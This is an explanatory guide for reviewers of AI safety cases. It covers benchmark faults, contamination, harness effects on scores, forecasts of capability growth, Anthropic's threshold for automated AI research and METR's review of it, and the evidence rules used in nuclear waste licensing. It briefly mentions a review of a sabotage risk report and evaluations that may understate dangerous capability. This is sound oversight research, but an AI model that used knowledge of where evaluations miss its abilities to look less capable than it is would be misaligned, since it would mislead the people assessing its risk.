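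The reviewer should look for a published audit of the benchmark, then ask the developer for the results on each item and read some of the failures. If 10% of the failures should have been passes, a random sample of 30 failures would contain at least one such mistake about 96% of the time.

### Exposure in training

OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes.

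OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identifier. These models had clearly been trained on some of the answers, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

Exposure usually raises a score, so on its own it does not undermine a claim of inability. If a model has seen the answers and still fails, that is a good reason to think it lacks the skill. Exposure is a bigger problem when a high score is the reassuring result. For example, the website company might train its filter on a public collection of attack requests, then report that the filter caught 99% of them. Exposure can also spoil comparisons. If an older model had seen the answers and a newer one had not, the newer model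 could be more capable and still get the same score.

A reviewer can check whether the benchmark's items were public before the developer trained the model, and whether the model does worse on a private set of similar difficulty. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks report record scores only on unpublished task sets. But a private set is harder to check for faulty items, so the reviewer should ask to see a sample in confidence.

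### The test setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions this takes compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another.

With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but never fell below 96.7% with the other. The same model could therefore score from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same benchmark.

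OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once the software kept its reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra later supported the complaint.

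The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a standard setup keeps comparisons between models fair. That is a good reason to use one for ranking models, but an attacker doesn't have to use it. To support a claim that a model can't do something, testers need to try at least as hard as the most capable user the claim covers.

ARC Prize promised to label the two kinds of result clearly, but the list of results on its website puts GPT-5.6's score of 7.78% and GPT-6's score of 99.95% in the same column without naming the setup for either. The 7.78% comes from the standard harness. The 99.95% must come from a different setup, since GPT-6 Astra's best score on the standard harness was 62.7%. The list also gives the newer GPT-6.2 a score of 100%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this too needed a special setup. Someone who cited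 the column as a record of progress would be mixing results from two different tests.

Refusals can also lower a score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions that most people find easy, such as counting the objects in a picture. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its attempts, and the researchers counted these as failures. Refusals are likely to be more common on questions about cyberattacks, and a user who finds a way around them may get the correct answer.

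The reviewer should ask which tools, time limits and safeguards the testers used, and read some of the failed attempts to see whether the model got stuck, hit a length limit or refused. It also helps to know whether more effort still raises the score, because if it does, the testers haven't found the limit of what the model can do.

### One success or every success

Kelly and colleagues arranged their 544 questions in groups of four close variants and gave each model six attempts at every question. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, got 68.7% right on a single try. In four tries, it had an 83.6% chance of at least one correct answer and a 52.6% chance of getting all four right.

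The right benchmark score to use depends on the premise it is meant to support. An attacker can run exploit code to see whether it works, so one success may be enough. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model may fail some tasks every time, but a single-try score can still badly understate the danger.

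A high score on single tries does not show that a model is reliable enough to serve as a filter that has to stop every attack. The five best models in the study got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. The drop was larger for some other models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

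Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these percentages probably overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks. They also did not measure how consistently people answer. People answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, but each person answered only once.

### Whether the tasks measure the right ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

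The review also found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, and that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The paper later gives 47.8% as the share of all benchmarks with contested definitions, but by its own figures that share should be about 37%. The reviewers' judgements were also somewhat subjective, as two experts who independently assessed 46 of the articles reached only moderate agreement.

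Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it would handle larger ones. A test can also measure an extra skill by accident. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, and a model that knows the answer may still get the format wrong.

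*Humanity's First Exam* reports an example of this problem, in which about 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. A model that miscounts the keys in a photograph may be able to count but unable to tell where one key ends and the next begins.

A test that is easy for people may not be easy for a model, so it is risky to argue that a model must be weak because it failed an easy test. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a poor result on a very easy test can be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. That argument is safer if other models that have the ability pass the same test.

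A reviewer should ask how the benchmark defines the ability, then look for reasons a model with that ability might still fail. The developer can test some of these separately, for example by checking whether the model can produce the required format when the question is trivial.

### Transfer to the use in the case

A valid test of one task may still be a poor guide to another. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would not have accepted many of them. The reference solutions in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines of code on average, so it would also be hard to infer from this benchmark how a model would manage a large project.

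Here the benchmark made the models look more useful than they were, but it could also make them look less dangerous than they are. A real attacker might have better tools than the testers, more time, or help from someone who can fix the model's mistakes. But the attacker might also face a defender who notices the first attempt, and the benchmark doesn't include one. A reviewer should list the differences between the test and the real use, and estimate whether each makes success more or less likely. If most make it more likely, a low score only weakly supports the premise.

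### Why a low score proves less than a high one

One genuine success shows that a model can do something at least sometimes. To show that it can't, the developer has to rule out every other explanation for its failures, including the possibility that it would succeed in a setup nobody has tried.

| Fault in the test | Effect on the score | Claim it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct answers | Too low | The model cannot do the task |
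| The setup discards useful reasoning | Too low | The model cannot do the task |
| The model refuses to try | Too low | The model cannot do the task |
| Tests accept incomplete answers | Too high | The model can do the task |
| The model saw the answers in training | Too high | The model can do the task |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without a skill would score low 95% of the time, and a model with the skill would score low 35% of the time because of a poor setup or faulty test items. A reviewer who starts out 50% confident that the model has the skill should be about 73% confident after a low score that the model lacks it. After a high score, the reviewer should be about 93% confident that the model has it.

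This advantage disappears when the case needs the model to succeed reliably. "The filter catches every attack" is as sweeping a claim as "the model cannot write exploit code", and a single failure refutes it. A high score is therefore not enough, and the developer also has to show that the filter works on attacks unlike those in the test.

### What happens when models reach the top of the scale

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. When OpenAI announced *GPT-6 Astra*, it reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A developer can't use a test to argue that a model lacks an ability if the model gets everything right. The developer has to find a harder test or rely on a different argument, such as one about safeguards. Anthropic faced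 this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 and replaced the saturated tests mainly with the survey of 16 employees.

A low benchmark score can become outdated quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness in September. A safety case that also covers a developer's future models therefore can't rely on the current model's low score without a forecast of how later models will score.

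Saturation can also hide progress, so equal scores may not mean that two models are equally dangerous. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model only had to pick one correct answer. When the test's makers later required both models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have reached its ceiling at 59%, although the set of questions also changed slightly between the two tests.

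The highest score a model can honestly reach on a benchmark can be well below 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit, and some of the apparent slowdown may have come from items that no honest solution could pass. A reviewer should find out what score a perfect model would get before treating a plateau as a limit on ability.

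### What developers should disclose

A reviewer can make few of these checks if the developer publishes only a score. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and wrote a reporting standard called STREAM, with 28 criteria. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, but most of it would suit other subjects. Among other things, developers should report:

- the threat that the test is about, and the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out
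- whether they chose those scores before running the test
- the number and format of the items, an example, and how they checked the answer key
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and how they tried to draw out its ability
- the number of runs, the uncertainty in the results, and how people did on the same test
- what evidence would show that their conclusion was wrong

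STREAM lets developers leave out dangerous or confidential details if they show them to an independent party that publishes a statement about them. It covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion and still have used a bad test. Its summary checklist also doesn't ask for information on whether the model saw the test items in training. This omission matters less for claims that a model can't do something, but it is a serious gap when a high score is offered as evidence of safety.

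Reed and colleagues checked reports on three models from spring 2025 (o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) against STREAM, a standard they had all helped to write. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's ability, or specific results that would have refuted the conclusions. The companies had published the reports before STREAM existed, but the gaps could still mislead readers. For example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest.

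### Why imperfect benchmarks are still useful

If reviewers rejected every benchmark with a known fault, they would have few left, and developers might fall back on opinion. A flawed benchmark can still be good evidence if the score is far enough from the level that would cause concern. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's items are faulty and mark every answer wrong. A model that scores 10% has solved about 14% of the sound items. If the developer had set 60% as the danger level in advance, the faulty items would not change the conclusion. But a model that scores 55% has solved about 79% of the sound items, so the same fault would hide a dangerous result.

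A bad setup is harder to allow for in this way. GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning set to "low", scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other, and nobody could have worked out the second score from the first. When a safety case claims that a model can't do something, a reviewer with limited time should therefore usually investigate the setup before the faulty items.

The developer can also make a narrower claim. In the website example, the model solved 4 of the 100 tasks, so unless the grading was too lenient, it *can* write working exploit code. The developer could instead say that the model solved 4% of these tasks with certain tools and a certain number of attempts. It would then have to argue for the premise its safety case depends on, that an attacker who succeeds that often poses little risk.

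## Premises that rest on forecasts

A benchmark score describes a model on the day of the test, but a safety case has to hold for months afterwards, so it also needs a forecast for those months. Reviewers can easily miss forecasts when listing premises, because authors often write them in the present tense or as part of the testing schedule.

### Where forecasts enter a case

Under a rule in its model card, Google DeepMind assumes that models it builds between tests will stay below the threshold. This is a prediction about models that don't exist yet. It is reasonable only if the last model tested was far enough below the threshold, and progress is slow enough, that no new model could reach it before the next test.

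Anthropic made a similar prediction. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope.

Developers also forecast that safeguards will be ready in time. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of planned improvements in security and other protections, which its policy describes as public goals, not hard commitments. A safety case that relies on one of these goals needs a separate argument that the company will meet it by a particular date. The date by which safeguards are needed can also change. After Anthropic launched its Mythos model, the security company Palo Alto Networks predicted that attackers would need six months to get comparable capabilities. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure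 Claude Mythos* reports that the company has since said this has "accelerated significantly". Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so it has some incentive to convey urgency, but a defender who had planned around the six months would still need to know about the change.

Other forecasts assume that a trend will hold, as sub-claim C does in the website example.

### How long a forecast lasts

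Suppose that a test measures an ability on a scale where doubling makes sense, such as the length of the tasks that a model can complete. The current model scores x, the danger threshold is m times as high, and the best score doubles every d months. After t months, the best score is:

x × 2^(t/d)

It reaches the threshold, which is m × x, when 2^(t/d) equals m. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the time at which the premise expires:

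t = d × log2(m)

The logarithm is the number of doublings that fit into the margin. A margin of 4 is two doublings, so the premise holds for a year if each doubling takes six months. At twice the pace, each doubling takes three months and the premise holds for six months.

Doubling times do change this much. METR estimates the length of software tasks that models can handle, measured by how long the tasks take people. It previously estimated that this length doubled every seven months. According to a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 update showed growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

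| Margin | Lasts, if doubling takes 7 months | Lasts, if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 14 months | 7.2 months |
| 8 | 21 months | 10.8 months |

A margin of 4, chosen to cover a year on the old trend, would run out almost five months early on the new one. Covering the full year would take a margin of 10. The forum post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. That may happen, but an author who counted on it would be using a second forecast to support the first.

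The age of the evidence should be counted from the day of the test. Anthropic's policy allows a Risk Report to describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. By then the evidence could be seven months old. If abilities doubled every 3.6 months, a fourfold safety margin would be nearly gone. The policy also calls for an extra analysis within 30 days of a finding that an internal model poses much greater risks, but this only helps if somebody notices the change.

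A mistake in the test also uses up part of the margin. If a poor setup made the model look half as capable as it was, the true margin was 2 instead of 4, and the premise expires one doubling time earlier. The doubling time can also change. If the first doubling takes six months and the second takes three, a margin of 4 lasts nine months. A reviewer should therefore calculate with the shortest doubling time that the evidence reasonably allows.

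When the case relies on a future safeguard, the reviewer has to compare the date the safeguard will be ready with the date the model is expected to reach the threshold. Suppose a filter will be ready in nine months and the model is expected to reach the threshold in twelve, which leaves the company three months to spare. If progress is twice as fast as expected, the model will reach the threshold in six months, three months before the filter is ready, even if the filter is finished on schedule.

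The formula is reliable only if doubling is steady. It fails for benchmark percentages near the top of the scale, since a score of 60% cannot double, and it cannot predict an ability that appears suddenly.

### How well forecasters have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts about AI with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

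| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

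Todd's two benchmark forecasts were more optimistic about AI progress than most people's. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

These results came between about five months and more than a year earlier than forecast, which is a large error for a safety case that has to hold for twelve months. The forecast about three-hour tasks was off by about eight months. If sub-claim C were wrong by as much, it would fail after about four months.

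Todd gives two main reasons for the errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters did not know whether it would stay fast, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also had not fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise two points in a year and expects two more the next year will guess much too low if the score is doubling every year.

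This is one writer's tally, and Todd chose which forecasts to include and scored some that were Todd's own. Some of the forecasts were informal, and Todd describes the formal ones as rushed. The misses are also less independent than they look, because many of them happened for the same reason, which is that progress stayed on the faster trend. However, most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far, and Todd's forecast for AI revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

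Forecasters look better in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Its respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, they predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%. Epoch AI called this fairly close, but it had first recorded the result as 66.3%, and the correction doubled the error. The biggest error was in cybersecurity, the area where a wrong forecast is worst for the website company. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low.

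A forecast a year ahead can be useful evidence, but recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress, which is the dangerous kind of error when a safety case argues that a model will stay weak. Reviewers should allow for this with a wider range. Moving every forecast eight months earlier would assume that the next surprise will resemble the last one.

### Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2"

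Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for AI that automates AI research is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and AI's own contribution to research is plausibly a large part of the reason. The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the work. The new rate must also be double what the company would otherwise expect.

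Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly multiplier. In the policy's example, a normal year of progress is equivalent to making a model's training run nine times as large. At double the rate, one year brings two years of progress, equivalent to a training run 81 times as large (9 × 9). Crossing this threshold would also affect other forecasts in the same safety case. If dangerous abilities keep pace with overall progress, their doubling time halves, and every safety margin lasts half as long.

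In the August 2026 Risk Report, which covered models as of 15 July, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains. Saturated tests had already led Anthropic to rely on a staff survey in February.

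The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Both versions gave the estimate, but only the private one added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is a fair criticism. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%, so an estimate of 1.97 is hardly evidence that the true figure is below 2.

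In a conclusion published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR team concluded that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

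Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's adaptation of an Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

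Estimates had also been rising as more data came in. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites one of at least 1.5 from about six weeks earlier and another of about 1.7, before METR's 1.9. The last increase came from including models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider who knew only the public models could reasonably have argued that progress had jumped once without a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

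Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), giving her personal opinion that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She also quoted Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Under the policy, a doubling that Anthropic only expects also counts, so "imminently" may be close to an admission that the threshold has already been met. This is hard to judge because the policy gives no date by which the expected doubling has to arrive.

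The baseline is another reason for doubt. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. According to Brinsa, Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was. Cotra gives the baseline as only the twelve months before October 2025. A slow stretch would distort the comparison more if the baseline were shorter, so anyone citing "twice as fast" should check which period was used as the baseline.

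A reader could also confuse the pace of progress with the productivity of researchers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This doesn't mean that the company passed the threshold six times over. Cotra's rough model shows why:

1. Overall capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast.
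2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on its old trend, the amount of work has to rise by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
3. The easiest improvements run out sooner at the faster pace, so after some months the figure may need to be about ten.

On this model, a twelvefold gain for researchers is roughly what we would expect if overall progress had doubled. But the match only weakly supports either figure, because employees voted in the polls with emoji, METR treated the results as very loose evidence, and Cotra calls the estimate of ten very uncertain.

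Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted relevant evidence, though publishing that evidence might not resolve it either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

METR treats the threshold as an early warning. Crossing it is a reason to take stronger precautions, even though a catastrophe may still be unlikely. METR could therefore accept that the risk was low without accepting that the threshold had not been crossed. In terms of the removal test, METR thought the conclusion about risk had enough support without Anthropic's forecast.

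Other things did depend on the forecast, including whether outside review could become compulsory. If it had, Anthropic would have had to share every section with at least one reviewer. METR reviewed only the section on automated research. The policy also recommends that any developer who crosses this threshold make a strong argument that its models will not help even state-backed users cause a catastrophe. A reviewer should therefore ask which duties a threshold claim lets the developer avoid, as well as whether it changes the estimated risk.

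The correction also came late, with METR's conclusion appearing 16 weeks after the date the August report covered. If abilities were doubling every 3.6 months, they would have doubled about once in that time, using up one of the two doublings in a fourfold margin.

### What makes a forecast usable

In the website example, sub-claim C is that new tools and prompting tricks "will not change this within twelve months". Nobody could say afterwards whether this had come true, since "this" might mean a score of 4%, a score of 10% or the absence of a real attack. A forecast that a reviewer can use needs five things. For the website company, they might look like this:

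- **A date.** The forecast covers the period up to 1 December 2027.
- **A test of whether it came true.** The model will solve no more than 16 of the benchmark's 100 tasks when the outside laboratory tries the best published tools and prompts.
- **A range.** The company expects a score of 8, and thinks there is a 90% chance that it will be between 5 and 14.
- **The forecaster's record.** The company lists its earlier forecasts of this kind and their results.
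- **An observation that withdraws it.** If the model scores 8 or more before 1 June, the company stops relying on the forecast.

The last condition follows from the expiry formula. The company expects the score to double from 4 to 8 in a year. If it doubles within six months, progress is at least twice as fast as expected, and the score could reach 16 before the year ends. The company would then have to take the model down or find another argument while it still had some margin.

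The test for a forecast must also stay the same. Anthropic listed an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes in its August report. Mowshowitz thought the new wording was acceptable, but expected that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find some way to ignore the crossing. A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold, but the reviewer should still score the old forecast against the old wording. Otherwise, a developer could always make its forecasts come true by changing the threshold.

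The range matters most when the estimate is close to the threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would have been much more informative if Anthropic had published the range of speed-ups it considered plausible.

Few forecasters have a long track record. The annual State of AI Report is an exception, having graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A reviewer can learn little from its 48% hit rate without knowing how difficult the forecasts were, since anyone can score well by predicting the obvious.

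Auditors can check forecasts more easily when they come with probabilities. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, giving five a chance of about 80% and five about 20%. One of the 80% predictions was that an AI without special training would play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. A forecaster whose 20% predictions come true about half the time is too cautious about AI, even if the correct predictions look impressive.

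Even so, five predictions are a small sample. Someone whose "80%" predictions come true only half the time would still get at least four of five right about 19% of the time. A reviewer should give a short record little weight and check who scored it. In this case, the author delegated much of the scoring to two AI models.

### Whether any decision can avoid a forecast

Every safety decision needs some forecast, so a developer might object that it is unfair to single out the ones in a safety case. Even a decision to hold a model back depends on a forecast of what other companies will do. Anthropic argues in its policy that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe if the others carried on.

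Leaving the forecast out doesn't help either. The August report's section on misalignment covers only present models, and Mowshowitz would have liked it to project ahead. Someone who relies on that section months later is still forecasting, but without Anthropic's information.

The developer can choose how much the safety case depends on the forecast. If the website company installed its filter now, it would not need to predict when the model will become dangerous enough to need one. But the filter costs money and will refuse some legitimate requests, and it may turn out to be unnecessary. For a small risk, a well-specified forecast may be the better choice. If an error could be catastrophic, the company should need a very good reason to wait.

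Testing more often also shortens the period the forecast must cover, but thorough tests take time. METR had access to Anthropic's data for eleven weeks. If abilities double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.6 in eleven weeks, so a developer that wants an assessment this thorough needs at least that much margin before the assessors start.

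## How other regulators and auditors accept outside evidence

Regulators in older industries also rely on work they did not do. A nuclear regulator can't drill its own boreholes at a proposed waste site, and a medicines agency can't run a trial of every drug. Over several decades they have written rules for when to accept outside evidence, and scandals have since tested some of those rules.

A reviewer can check outside evidence in four ways. They can ask whether the people who did the work were competent and whether they had a stake in the answer, and examine how those people did the work and recorded it. They can also repeat the work to check the result, or look for agreement with other evidence.

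### Nuclear waste: four ways to qualify old data

In the United States, anyone who wants to build a store for highly radioactive waste needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The applicant must collect its data under an approved quality assurance programme, which sets rules for things like calibrating instruments and keeping records, so that others can verify the work. But geologists had collected useful data long before any such programme existed. In 1988 the Commission published guidance, NUREG-1298, on how applicants could use this older data.

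There are four methods, set out in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Requirements for Qualification of Existing Data Not Generated Under a QA Program* (1988), a procedure that refers its users to NUREG-1298:

1. **Peer review.** Independent specialists examine the data and report on them.
2. **Corroborating data.** The applicant shows that other existing data support the data in question, and explains the inference that connects them. The confidence this adds depends on how many independent datasets there are and how carefully people gathered them.
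3. **Confirmatory testing.** Somebody measures the same property again under an approved programme, with either the original method or a different one.
4. **An equivalent programme.** The applicant shows that the original researchers worked under controls as good as the approved ones.

An applicant can combine these methods to increase confidence in the data. Every method except peer review also requires a separate technical review, so an applicant can't qualify data just by showing that the paperwork was in order.

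The laboratory's staff also had to weigh 13 attributes of the data, such as the researchers' qualifications, the equipment and any earlier audits. One attribute was how important the data were to showing that the store would meet its safety objectives. A draft industry standard from the same year had a similar list without this attribute, and Kennedy (1988), a section leader at the Commission, sent back a marked-up copy with it added. The removal test follows the same reasoning, that data deserve more checking when more of the conclusion depends on them.

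The draft standard explicitly required data from journals, technical reports and conference proceedings to be qualified too. Kennedy also said a peer review report should contain a clear statement of what the reviewers examined, each reviewer's signature, any minority opinions, and information on each reviewer's qualifications and independence. DeepMind's "expert consensus" would have met almost none of these criteria.

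### The Yucca Mountain emails

The US Department of Energy planned to bury radioactive waste in Yucca Mountain, Nevada. Its safety assessment needed an estimate of net infiltration, the amount of rain that sinks below the reach of plant roots and evaporation. Water can damage the waste containers and carry radioactive material away, so a low figure is reassuring. The department took its figures from a computer model built by scientists at the US Geological Survey (USGS).

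In March 2005 Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman announced that some of these scientists might have falsified records about computer modelling of infiltration and climate (*Statement From Secretary of Energy, Samuel Bodman*, 2005). The Washington Times (2005) quoted an employee who claimed to keep "2 sets of files", one to satisfy quality assurance and one containing what the scientists had really used. The employee also offered to "make up more stuff" if anyone wanted further proof.

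The discovery depended on a legal ruling. According to GAO's *Yucca Mountain* (2006), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the department had to publish every document relevant to its licence application. In August 2004 a licensing board ruled that it had not done so, because it had skipped about four million archived emails by people who had left the project. The department's contractor found the messages when it began reading those emails. The department's inspector general later found more worrying emails among those that staff had already read. Those staff had sorted the emails by relevance to the licence, and there was no evidence that they had considered quality problems.

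The Department of Energy then had to decide whether it could still trust the USGS infiltration figures. In February 2006 it defended them with corroborating data. Its *Evaluation of Technical Impact on the Yucca Mountain Project Technical Basis* (2006) cites NUREG-1298 in support of this method, compares the figures with estimates for other dry parts of the western United States, and concludes that they are consistent.

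This support was weaker than it sounds. Published estimates for a single area of Nevada differed by up to a factor of five, so a badly wrong figure for Yucca Mountain could also have looked consistent with them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a correct estimate would fall within the published range 90% of the time, and one that was wrong by a factor of three would do so 70% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident in the USGS figure should then be only about 56% confident after learning that it falls within the range.

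Some of the support was also less independent than it looked. The department cited a panel of seven experts who had considered infiltration in 1997, but one of the people who wrote the emails had briefed that panel. One expert built a separate model that gave similar results, but he used the project's weather data.

The experts' estimates also gave little reassurance. The USGS model put average infiltration in the present climate at 3.6 millimetres a year, with a range of 1.2 to 8.8. The seven experts' central estimates ran from 3.9 to 21.1, all above the USGS average. The department wrote that the experts' values "compare favorably" with the model's results. That description is generous, especially since higher infiltration makes the site look less safe.

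### What happened when another laboratory redid the work

The department also paid Idaho National Laboratory to review the original software and data, and Sandia National Laboratories to build a replacement model. Sandia's estimates of present infiltration were about three times the USGS estimates. A reader who knew only this would probably conclude that the USGS scientists had understated the danger.

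The U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an independent board of scientists that Congress had created to review the project, came to the opposite view. Its *Technical Evaluation of U.S. Department of Energy Yucca Mountain Infiltration Estimates* (2007) found no significant errors in either model's calculations, and the models gave similar answers when they used the same inputs. Their results had differed mainly because of their inputs. Sandia's scientists had not used all of the USGS's soil and rock measurements from the site and had not calibrated their model to infiltration measured there.

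The board thought that Sandia's higher figures fitted less well with temperatures and salt concentrations deep inside the mountain. Measurements from the mountain are better corroboration than a regional average because they are more likely to distinguish between the two estimates. But the salt evidence may be less one-sided than the board's summary suggests, because the department's 2006 evaluation includes a salt-based estimate of 7 to 14 millimetres a year, well above the USGS average.

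One clear advantage of Sandia's approach was that it represented the uncertainty more fully. But the department then used a statistical adjustment that favoured the lower end of Sandia's range, to make it fit the data behind its other models. The board refused to endorse the adjustment because it lacked a strong technical basis. It recommended that the department requalify the USGS measurements that had documentation problems and put them back into the estimate.

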